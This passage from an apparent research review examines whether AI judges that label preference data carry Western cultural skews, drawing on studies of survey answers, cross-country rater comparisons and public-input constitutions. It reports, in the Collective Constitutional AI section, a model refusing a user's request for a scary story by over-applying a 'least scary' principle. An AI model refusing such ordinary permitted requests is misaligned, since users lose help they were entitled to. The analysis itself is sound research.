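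Some of the shrinkage follows from the method. Portugal and Brazil share one set of model answers because interviewers used Portuguese in both. Kenya's scores come mostly from English, the language of 86% of the Kenyan interviews, so they were unlikely to be far from Britain's. The study also covers only one small model, from 2024. But the results for divisive moral questions are consistent with *LLMs and Cultural Values*, where changing the language hardly affected the models' answers about homosexuality and abortion.

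### Random error, bias and the number of labels

The direction of the skew has replicated much better than the details. Models from several countries lean towards self-expression values, and translating the questions doesn't reliably remove the models' resemblance to a few rich countries. But changing the prompt often changes which model is the most Western and which Western country it resembles most.

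*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a task closer to judging. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between two options, such as which country has the more interesting culture or which outcome is better. The prompt either gave no further context or presented the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts (an average correlation of 0.96), but on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

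Changing the context significantly affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices between countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce. All five models were more favourable than average to countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and less favourable when they had no context.

This pattern matters for preference labels because more labels can remove random error but not bias. Suppose that a population would prefer the individualist response in 50% of family disputes, while an AI judge prefers it in 60%. The judge's lean is then 0.10. If its verdicts on different disputes are independent, the expected squared error in the share it reports from n labels is:

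0.10² + (0.60 × 0.40) / n

This is 0.0100 + 0.0024 with 100 labels and 0.0100 + 0.000024 with 10,000. The extra labels remove nearly all of the random part but none of the part due to the lean, so the developer's estimate of the share is very precise but still wrong.

Random error can do harm even in a large dataset. If a judge reverses a fifth of its verdicts at random, a response that should win 80% of the time wins only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the ideal gap between the two responses' reward scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. That response still scores higher, and more labels make the correct order easier to learn. But a consistent bias can reverse the order in a close case, and the reward model then learns the wrong order more reliably as labels are added.

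Some instability biases labels consistently instead of adding random error. Seeds can vary from one label to the next, so their effects tend to average out. But if a developer uses the same prompt for 100,000 labels, any bias from its wording affects all of them. Varying the prompt turns some of this bias into random error, and Bai and colleagues did something similar when they drew a principle at random for each comparison. But averaging over several prompts still only shows how the judge responds to those prompts, which may not match what any population would choose.

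Averaging over several judges has the same limit. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map had an average score of 0.59 on the secular axis, because the traditional and secular models partly cancelled each other out. On the self-expression axis, where they all leaned the same way, the average was 2.97, about 2.6 units above the average country. If the models' judgments follow their survey answers, a panel of all ten would give steadier labels than most of its members but would still lean toward self-expression.

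## AI judges compared with human raters from different countries

To find out whether models judge the way they answer surveys, researchers can compare their labels with those of people from different countries.

Some researchers compared models with people from different countries before AI judges became common. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined existing datasets and models that judge whether behaviour is socially acceptable or whether a text is hate speech. They collected 16,299 labels for 600 items from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries, then checked whose labels the datasets and models matched best. These were mostly the labels of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The labels of nonbinary people and non-native English speakers were among those matched least.

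The average item received about 27 labels, too few to compare 87 countries one by one, so the result is about broad groups. The result applies to the datasets as well as the models, so replacing an AI judge with human annotators wouldn't necessarily remove a Western lean. The comparison doesn't show why the labels resemble those of some groups more than others.

### American and Chinese raters on the same pictures

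Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, chose material on which they expected two populations to disagree. They generated 626 pictures, half showing American food, clothing or buildings and half showing Chinese counterparts. They paired each picture with an opinion question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

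Five American and five Chinese raters, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, scored the pictures. Raters within each group agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' scores was only −0.12, and the scores differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups could tell which culture a picture came from, so they disagreed about how good or suitable something was.

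Lee and colleagues then gave the pictures to six AI judges, three from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-3-VL-Flash). The table shows how far the judges' scores were from each group's, in points on the five-point scale.

| Pictures | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
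| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the judges' scores were closer to those of the Chinese raters, the opposite of what the survey studies suggest. This probably has little to do with Chinese values, since a judge that gave every picture a 4 would probably produce similar results. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and they averaged about 4.0 for American pictures and 3.8 for Chinese ones. By contrast, the American raters averaged 2.2 points less for Chinese pictures than for American ones, and each group of human raters scored pictures from its own culture higher than the other group did.

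Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the lean depends on their choice of pictures. In their smaller check with 60 real photographs, the judges were 0.18 points closer to the Chinese raters on the Chinese photographs and 0.39 points closer to the American raters on the American ones, which averages out to a slight American lean.

Changing the prompt from English to Chinese made almost no difference to the judges' scores, and the model's country of origin made a small difference. American models leaned towards the Chinese raters by about 0.10 points less than Chinese models did, but on Chinese pictures, models from both countries leaned towards the Chinese raters. GLM-5, a Chinese model, matched the American raters most closely on American pictures.

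Cultural prompting had more effect. The researchers told the judges to respond as a typical American or a typical Chinese person, and in some prompts added an age range and social media habits. These details made little difference. When the nationality matched the culture in the picture, the judges' scores differed from those of that culture's raters by an average of 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it didn't.

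The judges had most trouble scoring Chinese pictures as an American would. Lee and colleagues put the judges' scores on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' view) to +1 (the American raters' view). For Chinese pictures, the average over all prompts was −0.35, and an American persona raised it only to −0.20. Llama 4 Scout was the only judge to cross the midpoint. Even the best combination of model, language and persona was 1.26 points from the American raters on these pictures.

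Lee and colleagues interpret the lean that remained after cultural prompting as a failure of cultural orientation, distinct from the judges' reluctance to give low scores. Their results don't separate the two very well, because the reluctance also remained and could still explain the lean. Where the American raters' consensus was 2 or lower, even the most effective American persona got judges to score that low only 22% to 27% of the time.

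Showing the judges five other pictures with human scores, one for each point on the scale, didn't help either. This moved the average for Chinese pictures slightly further towards the Chinese raters, to between −0.40 and −0.44, and it barely mattered whether the example scores came from Americans or Chinese people. Adding examples to an American persona also undid most of the persona's effect, taking the average from −0.20 back to between −0.30 and −0.37.

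A judge standing in for a particular public has to predict what that public would dislike, and these judges were bad at imitating disapproval. This could matter a lot when a judge grades one response at a time. It is less of a problem for preference labels, because a judge that scores everything a point too high still picks the same winner from a pair. The study also covers tastes in food, clothing and buildings, and a model might be closer to Chinese raters on food but closer to Americans on divorce.

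### Three reasons a judge and a rater can disagree

*JuICE*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural errors, includes a story set in Indonesia that presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell. To an Indonesian reader, jasmine suggests funerals and ceremonies. An AI judge could approve of the passage for three different reasons:

- **Missing knowledge.** The judge doesn't know what Indonesians associate with jasmine.
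- **Weakness in the language.** The judge reads Indonesian poorly and misses the reference or its tone.
- **Different values.** The judge understands the passage and the association, but cares less than an Indonesian reader would about respecting it.

A note about funerals would help if the judge lacked knowledge of them, and a translation would help if its Indonesian were weak. If the judge still approved of the passage with both, different values would be a more plausible explanation, although a tendency to give high scores could have the same effect.

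Missing knowledge can make a judge's labels look Western if the judge fills the gap with a Western assumption, but only a difference in values counts as a value skew. Another story in the benchmark puts a Bangladeshi character in a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A judge that lacks this local knowledge could accept the coffee shop even if its values aren't skewed toward the West.

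### Judges on cultural errors

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find such errors in stories, creative ideas and practical advice. It covers 1,050 responses written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two language models marked errors in each response. An error entered the dataset only if every human annotator for that response had either marked it or confirmed it, which left 7,470 marked passages.

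The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of these passages (its recall), and 46% of the passages it marked were in the dataset (its precision). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious and had a higher precision, 0.55, but a recall of only 0.36. Requiring unanimity probably understates precision, because a judge gets no credit for a real error that one annotator rejected or nobody noticed. It would also help to know how many of the errors found by one native speaker would be found by a second working independently.

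The table gives the range of recall on each type of error for the six judges with the best F1 scores.

| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36–72% |
| Wrong facts about a culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong connotations, such as jasmine | 25–55% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

The judges were better at catching wrong statements than at noticing what a local reader would find missing. Giving Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, definitions and examples of each type of error increased its recall on the subtler types by 6.8 percentage points, but its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. A judge instructed to look for wrong connotations still needs local knowledge to recognize them, such as what jasmine means in Indonesia.

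*JuICE* warns against ranking countries by how well judges do on them, because the errors differ in kind and difficulty from country to country. In the Bengali responses, 60% of the errors that people found were language mistakes, which may have distracted annotators from subtler cultural errors.

### Five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how AI judges and people from five African communities scored 199 AI-generated picture stories about living with diabetes. Nineteen people rated how well the stories about their own community fitted its culture, from 0 to 100. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scored the stories on the same scale.

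| Community | Correlation between judges and people | Agreement among the people |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82–0.89 | about 0.6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67–0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39–0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26–0.40 | about 0.6 |

The correlations are imprecise because there were only about 40 stories per community, but the gap between the Luo and AmaXhosa results is too large to be chance. The lowest Luo correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.90, compared with 0.10 to 0.63 for the highest AmaXhosa correlation. Unreliable human scores can't explain the gap, because the AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did. Language can't explain it either, because both sets of stories were in English. The most likely explanation is the AI judges' lack of knowledge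 about AmaXhosa life, although raters from the two communities may also have had different ideas of what makes a story fit.

The Xichangana result is harder to interpret. The raters gave nearly all the stories low scores, with an average of 24.5, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. The judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. These stories were also the only ones in Portuguese, and one rater complained that the grammar sounded Brazilian. Another objected to a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which is disrespectful in Mozambique. A judge could have missed the Brazilian grammar because its Portuguese was weak, and the hat because it didn't know the custom, but the overall scores don't distinguish these causes.

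The errors went in both directions. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than Kikuyu raters did. Neither excessive generosity nor Western bias alone would obviously produce this mixture.

### Fluent Igbo and wrong answers

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) scored models' language and knowledge separately. They asked models about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, including what it means when a kola nut breaks into exactly five parts. A linguist who speaks Igbo natively scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged 1,238 of the same answers, all from other models.

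The judge and the linguist had a weighted kappa of 0.833 on language quality. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was below 0.115 on the accuracy and richness of the cultural content, where the judge was much too generous. The judge also scored answers 0.79 points too high on how well they suited the situation, although it ranked them in nearly the same order as the linguist.

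A possible reason is that the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, doesn't know Igbo culture well enough to reliably notice when another model makes something up. The linguist rated only 26% of the judge's own explanations fully correct, even though it chose the right option 97% of the time when the same questions were multiple choice.

The high agreement on language probably overstates how well the judge would compare two fluent answers, because many of the Igbo answers had collapsed into repetition or gibberish, and a judge doesn't need much Igbo to tell those from readable text. For cultural content, the linguist gave most answers a 0, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same. The study had only one human rater, so it can't show how much two Igbo linguists would disagree.

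AI judges do better when they are given the relevant cultural knowledge. In *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026), GPT-5 scored models' explanations of social norms and symbols against reference descriptions. Across 400 responses, its scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained annotators. On whether a response was correct, the judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.79, close to the 0.82 between the annotators themselves. The material came from well over a hundred countries, so the three annotators couldn't have relied on their own upbringing and presumably checked the responses against the references too. This is good evidence that a judge can apply a norm that has been described to it, but weaker evidence that people who live by the norm would agree with the result.

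### How an overall score can hide disagreement

The most favorable result for AI judges comes from *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In its cultural test, a user asks for help with something ordinary but is about to make a cultural mistake, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. The judge, GPT-5.2, decides whether a model's reply accounts for the problem. In a check of 350 replies, the judge agreed with human raters from seven countries 87.6% of the time (kappa 0.75). For 700 replies to requests designed to elicit harmful content, agreement was 82.9% (kappa 0.66).

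This task is easier than it may sound because the judge's prompt includes a short, direct version of each question, in which the mistake is the main subject. The judge doesn't have to find the mistake in a long message and can focus on checking whether the reply mentions it. That is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding which of two replies a Turkish user would prefer.

Choi and colleagues also combined the results from all seven countries, each of which had 50 replies and one human rater. The judge agreed with the raters on 87.6% of the 350 replies, which leaves about 43 disagreements. If six of the countries had four disagreements each, the seventh would have 19, and the judge would agree with that country's rater 62% of the time. Nothing suggests this happened, but the overall figure would be the same if it had.

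Results for each country can still hide the disagreements that matter most for training. Suppose groups A and B each label the same 100 pairs of responses. They agree with each other on 90 pairs and disagree on the other ten, which are contested pairs. An AI judge does well on the uncontested pairs and usually sides with group A on the rest:

| Pairs | Judge agrees with A | Judge agrees with B |
|---|---|---|
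| 90 uncontested | 81 | 81 |
| 10 contested | 9 | 1 |
| All 100 | 90 | 82 |

The judge matches group B's preference in only one in ten of the pairs on which the groups differ. Its agreement rate is still 82% with group B and 86% overall, so a developer who saw only these totals would probably approve it for both groups.

High agreement can also come from a lack of variety in the labels. If two judges each call 95% of responses safe, at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) without having read any of them. Kappa corrects for this:

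κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here observed and chance agreement are both 0.905, so kappa is 0. The figures reported for Choi and colleagues' cultural test imply chance agreement of only about 50%, so high chance agreement doesn't explain their good result.

It does affect the comparison of six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). The judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked GPT-4o-mini's responses to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and to requests concerning violence, crime and similar dangers. The table gives some of the English results, with raw agreement followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

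| Question for the judges | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

The judges agreed 85% of the time on the cultural sensitivity of advice, but by alpha this was only slightly better than chance. For responses about violence and crime, they agreed less on cultural sensitivity than on any other criterion. Results in five other languages were similar, though the figures for advice in French and Farsi are identical throughout, so one set is probably a copying error.

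The judges disagreed in English too, so weakness in a language can't be the main reason for their disagreement. Part of the reason seems to be that the criterion is ambiguous. The researchers found that Gemini's explanations sometimes used "cultural sensitivity" to mean mentioning a user's culture and sometimes to mean avoiding stereotypes. The word "wise" in a constitution is similarly open to interpretation. The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether any judge was right, or whose idea of sensitivity each one was closest to.

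### Which causes these studies can identify

Most of these studies test knowledge, so by themselves they don't show that judges have skewed values. The table lists what each study design can establish.

| Study | What it compares | Cause it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Santy and colleagues | Labels with those of broad groups of people | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Judges with two groups that recognized the same pictures | Different tastes among the people, but not among the judges, whose scoring habits get in the way |
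| *JuICE* | Judges with native speakers, by type of error | Missing knowledge and weakness in the language, though less clearly for subtle errors |
| Ochieng and colleagues | Judges with members of five communities | Probably missing knowledge, where the stories were all in English |
| Uzor and colleagues | A judge with one linguist, on language and content separately | Missing knowledge |
| Vo and Koyejo | A judge that has reference norms with trained annotators | None directly, but supplied knowledge seems to help |
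| Choi and colleagues | One judge with raters from seven countries combined | None |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Judges with one another | None, though it rules out weakness in the language as the main cause |

The claim that AI judges prefer what Westerners prefer therefore has much less support than the claim that models answer surveys like Westerners. Missing knowledge is still a serious problem. If a judge rewards made-up answers that sound confident, a model trained on its ratings will give an Igbo user bad answers, whatever the judge's values are. A developer could reduce that problem with reference material or local reviewers, but these might not help when a judge has accurate information about a custom and still favors answers that tell people to ignore it.

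To separate a judge's values from gaps in its knowledge, researchers could give it pairs of responses about family, religion or authority that raters disagree on, along with the local facts a rater would know, in a language it reads well. The judge would have to choose one response from each pair, with each shown first half the time, so that neither generous scoring nor a preference for the first option could decide the result. If its choices still matched those of Swedish raters more often than those of Nigerian raters, missing knowledge would no longer be a good explanation.

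## How AI judges apply principles written by the public

A written principle should reduce the influence of a judge's own values. If the public has asked for honesty, a judge that prefers tactful responses should still pick the more honest response, even if it is blunt. But a principle is usually a single sentence, and the judge has to decide what it means for each pair of responses.

### What one sentence leaves to the judge

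Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists 75 principles based on statements that about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on in 2023. A judge could apply these principles to the earlier question from a user whose parents object to their choice of spouse. Response A said the choice was the user's alone, while response B suggested waiting and looking for an outcome the whole family could accept.

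One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". It has no bearing on this pair, but a judge in Constitutional AI cannot mark a principle as irrelevant, because the program reads its probabilities for A and B regardless. Unless those probabilities are about equal, the label depends on something other than the principle.

The principle of choosing the "most respectful" response applies, but A shows more respect for the user's wishes and B for the parents'. The judge has to decide whose wishes deserve more respect.

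Principles can also conflict. Choosing the response that most respects human autonomy favors A, while choosing the one that most helps communities "flourish together" probably favors B. If one principle is drawn at random for each pair, as Bai and colleagues did, the judge never has to weigh these two against each other, and both are equally likely to be drawn even if the public cares much more about one of them. Developers can instead give the judge the whole list at once and leave the weighing to it.

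A few of the principles give almost no guidance. One is to choose the "most acceptable" response, with no mention of who should find it acceptable. Because each principle is equally likely to be drawn, the judge applies this one to about as many labels as the principle against torture, slavery and cruelty.

### How often models agree about a principle

Clifford, Amir and colleagues measured these kinds of discretion separately in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). They used three datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. Language models read some of the choices and wrote principles that might explain them, such as preferring the response with bullet points or the one with more detailed justification. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, then applied a sample of the principles to new pairs. For each principle and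 pair, a model could answer A, B or "not applicable".

The researchers also tested how a judge combines principles. They gave a model a list of 30 principles and asked for one overall verdict on each pair, then compared this with a simple count of the model's votes on the individual principles. If three principles favor A and one favors B, A always wins the count, but a judge that gives the most weight to the principle favoring B may pick B.

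| Comparison | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Two models: does the principle apply? | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| One model run twice: does it apply? | 87.0% | not reported |
| Two models: which response does it favor? | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| One model run twice: which response does it favor? | 80.5% | not reported |
| Judge's verdict and vote count: which response wins? | 73.4% | 78.4% |

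The figures on which response a principle favors include only cases where both judgments were that the principle applied. So even when two models agreed that a principle applied, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time about which response it favored.

Much of that disagreement is noise, since a model disagreed with itself about a fifth of the time. A rough calculation can separate this noise from real differences between models. Suppose each model has a usual answer for every case and gives it with probability p. Two runs of the same model then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.805 when p is about 0.89. Two models would also agree 80.5% of the time on cases where their usual answers are the same, but only 19.5% of the time where they are opposite. For the average to be 72.2%, their usual answers would have to be opposite in about 14% of cases.

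The stronger models differed less. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, with margins of error of seven to ten points. This is close to the average of 80.5% for one model run twice, but strong models may agree with themselves more often than that, so some real differences between them could remain. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed only 65% to 67% of the time.

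This isn't very reassuring. Models from different companies could agree on what "respectful" means because they learned it from similar text, and the public that wrote the principle might still mean something else. Clifford and colleagues didn't measure culture or use principles written by the public. Many of their principles concern formatting or detail, so the results may not carry over to principles about family or religion.

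The comparison with the vote count is more worrying for anyone who hopes a written list will control the judge. The judge's verdicts matched 64.5% of people's actual choices, while the vote count matched 60.7% and guessing would match 50%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge can do better by filling gaps in the principles with its own background preferences. This helps when the people in the dataset share those preferences but would presumably hurt when they don't, and reading the principles wouldn't show which was the case.

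Rewriting the principles helped with this part of the problem. The refined versions often include an exception, such as preferring complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". With the refined principles, the judge and the vote count agreed more often, and their accuracy was nearly equal (65.5% and 64.6%). But two models were hardly more likely than before to agree on which response a principle favored. A judge can use exceptions to decide between conflicting principles, but exceptions don't define what words like "accurate" or "respectful" cover.

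### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization in San Francisco, produced the 75 public principles and trained a model on them. They believe it was the first language model trained on principles that came from a public process. The process had six steps:

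1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. All of them had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilot runs without this requirement had attracted more spam.
2. Participants voted on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, using a website called Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and anyone who had cast 30 votes could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
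3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. They ranked these by how well they did across groups of participants with different opinions.
5. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and merged overlapping ones to get 75 principles.
6. They reworded each one as an instruction to a judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

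The rewording changes the principle from requiring a respectful response to choosing the most respectful one. Someone who wants a chatbot to be respectful may not want the most respectful response every time, especially if a slightly less respectful one is more useful. Pourdavood suspects that superlatives like "most respectful" push Claude's survey answers to extremes.

The ranking in the fourth step used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on how they voted. The score for a statement s is the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

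GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

The cutoff was 0.723. A statement would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff if 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with it. It would score only 0.475 if 95% of one group and half of the other agreed. The formula prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes most statements that people disagree about.

Two of the statements that failed this way were about a question on which cultures differ. One said that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other said that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups of Americans, so the final constitution contains a principle about autonomy and another about the common good without ranking them. This left the training process to determine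 how the AI weighs the individual against the community.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models using Bai and colleagues' method, one with the public constitution and the other, the standard model, with Anthropic's own. They kept everything else the same, including the prompts, the human data on helpfulness and the random seeds. In both cases, a language model applied the principles. Participants didn't label any pairs, and they voted without seeing examples of model behavior. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also acknowledge that their method left trade-offs between principles to the model.

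The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge, but the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes. American raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

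On OpinionQA, the benchmark of American opinion polls, both models matched liberals better than conservatives, and the public constitution made no measurable difference to this pattern. It lowered the match with every political group by two to three percentage points, probably because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. A constitution from a representative sample of Americans therefore didn't make the model's opinions more representative of Americans. That might be because the principles have little to do with politics, or because the judge and the model's earlier training had more influence than the constitution. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

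In some examples, the public model does follow the text, perhaps too closely. When asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to the "least scary" principle. The participant who suggested that principle may have been thinking of a chatbot that frightens people, and probably few of those who voted for it wanted to ban ghost stories that users ask for. But nobody asked the voters about this, and a judge that applies the principle to ghost stories is following its wording.

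The researchers used the same method of judging for both constitutions, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the text. To show the effect of the judge, they would have needed to keep the public constitution and change the judge, or compare the judge's labels with the participants' labels. They report no direct test of whether the public model follows the principles as the public understood them.

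### A non-Western audience for the judge to imagine

Four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own 2023 constitution address Western skew directly. The first is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". The other three refer to non-Western cultural traditions "of any sort", to people with a non-Western education or background, and to people from less industrialized, rich or capitalistic societies. Together, the four cover every trait in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) except the last. If the program draws every principle equally often, about 7% of the labels are based on these four.

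No member of this audience takes part in the labelling, so the judge has to predict how one would react. But people outside the West don't all take offense at the same things. In the marriage question, a judge that predicts the reaction of a father in Lahore will probably choose response B. If it predicts the reaction of his daughter, who wants to marry someone else, it may well choose A. Both belong to a non-Western audience, and the principle doesn't specify whose reaction matters.

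AI judges would probably be bad at applying the non-Western principles. Even when the prompt named a country, Durmus and colleagues' model exaggerated that country's disapproval, and Lee and colleagues' judges understated it. The non-Western principles don't name a country.

Some of the skew would remain even if a judge predicted offense perfectly. A Nigerian reader might find two responses inoffensive but think only one gives wise advice. Principles about avoiding offense would not help the judge choose between them, and in other cases they might lead it to choose a vague response over a useful one.

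It's unclear how much effect the four principles had. Durmus and colleagues' model was trained with similar principles and still gave mostly Western answers, but there was no copy trained without them for comparison, so we can't tell whether they made its answers less Western.

Replacing the company's constitution with one from the American public removed the only instructions to consider readers outside the West. One of the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues showed to participants said that the AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives, but none of the final 75 principles mentions them, and the paper doesn't explain why. The anonymized votes are public, so it should be possible to find out whether the statement missed the cutoff. The 75 do include principles about accepting people of all races and religions and treating everyone equally well, which partly overlap with that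 statement, but a public has no particular reason to write principles that protect people outside it.

Anthropic has since moved away from lists. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, describes in detail the values and behavior the company wants and is written mainly for Claude. It gives reasons, whereas the 2023 version gave short instructions. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

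Including the reasons for a principle could reduce a judge's discretion in some cases. If a principle about autonomy came with the explanation that adults usually know their own circumstances best, a judge could infer that it applies less strongly to a 12-year-old. But explanations also give the judge more text to interpret, and "good judgment" is at least as open to cultural differences as "wise". An experiment like Clifford and colleagues' could give several models the same principles with and without reasons, and check whether the reasons bring the models' verdicts closer to those of the people who wrote the principles.

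### People in 19 countries and the Model Spec

OpenAI more directly compared people with a model applying a written text, its Model Spec. This document sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI uses it as a framework for training, evaluation and governance. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. The prompts concerned subjects on which reasonable people might want different behavior, and three of the four responses reflected different opinions about how best to answer. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

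People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness, and objectivity. Disagreement was most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Agreement of 80% on prompts chosen for their subjectivity is higher than the survey studies might suggest. But about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and OpenAI's post doesn't break down the agreement rate by country, so agreement could be lower in other countries. Participants also had to be able to read English, so those from Kenya, India and Japan were probably more similar to Americans than their compatriots are.

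The study also can't show whether a participant who disagrees with the model objects to the Model Spec itself or only to GPT-5's reading of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of model biases the interpretation, partly because the model has already learned from human preferences. It gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could lead to different rankings depending on how one reads it.

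OpenAI used the disagreements to revise the Model Spec. In one version of the process, a model looked for patterns in them, proposed changes to the wording, and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to people's. This is a promising way to correct for a skewed judge because nobody has to know where the skew comes from. If a judge keeps interpreting "respectful" in a way that the public rejects, the wording can be changed until the judge's rankings match the public's. But the new wording compensates for the skew of one particular judge, so a different model might apply it in a way that nobody intended. OpenAI says that the results can change with the base model.

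The participants had no say in the original text, but they wrote criteria of their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rated how much various features of a response mattered for each prompt and could add others. This produced about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

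The researchers tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Participants preferred the response that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined the participants' rankings into one for each prompt, the criteria agreed with the combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. This gap suggests that the criteria capture the group's preferences much better than those of any given member.

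One published example shows how much discretion a scorer has even when the criteria are written for a single prompt. A parent asks for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion in the short version requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat's response received credit for this, but it tells the parent to treat people with kindness and respect, leaves a blank for the family's own belief, and never says that the relationships are morally equal. The scorer apparently counted a tolerant tone as moral approval. Hitzig and colleagues don't report whether people or a model did the scoring.

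The example also shows a limit of combining ratings from many countries. Some participants may have come from places where most people would reject that criterion, but the short version keeps the criteria with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. The full version preserves more of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes one participant's criterion that the response should give relevant Islamic context and another criterion that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it.

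None of these experiments had a non-Western public write principles and then label the same cases that an AI judge labeled, so there is still no direct measurement of how far a judge departs from what such a public meant. CoVal comes closest, because the same people wrote criteria and ranked responses, but they were a mixed international group and the published results don't separate them by country.

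### Using one AI judge to check another

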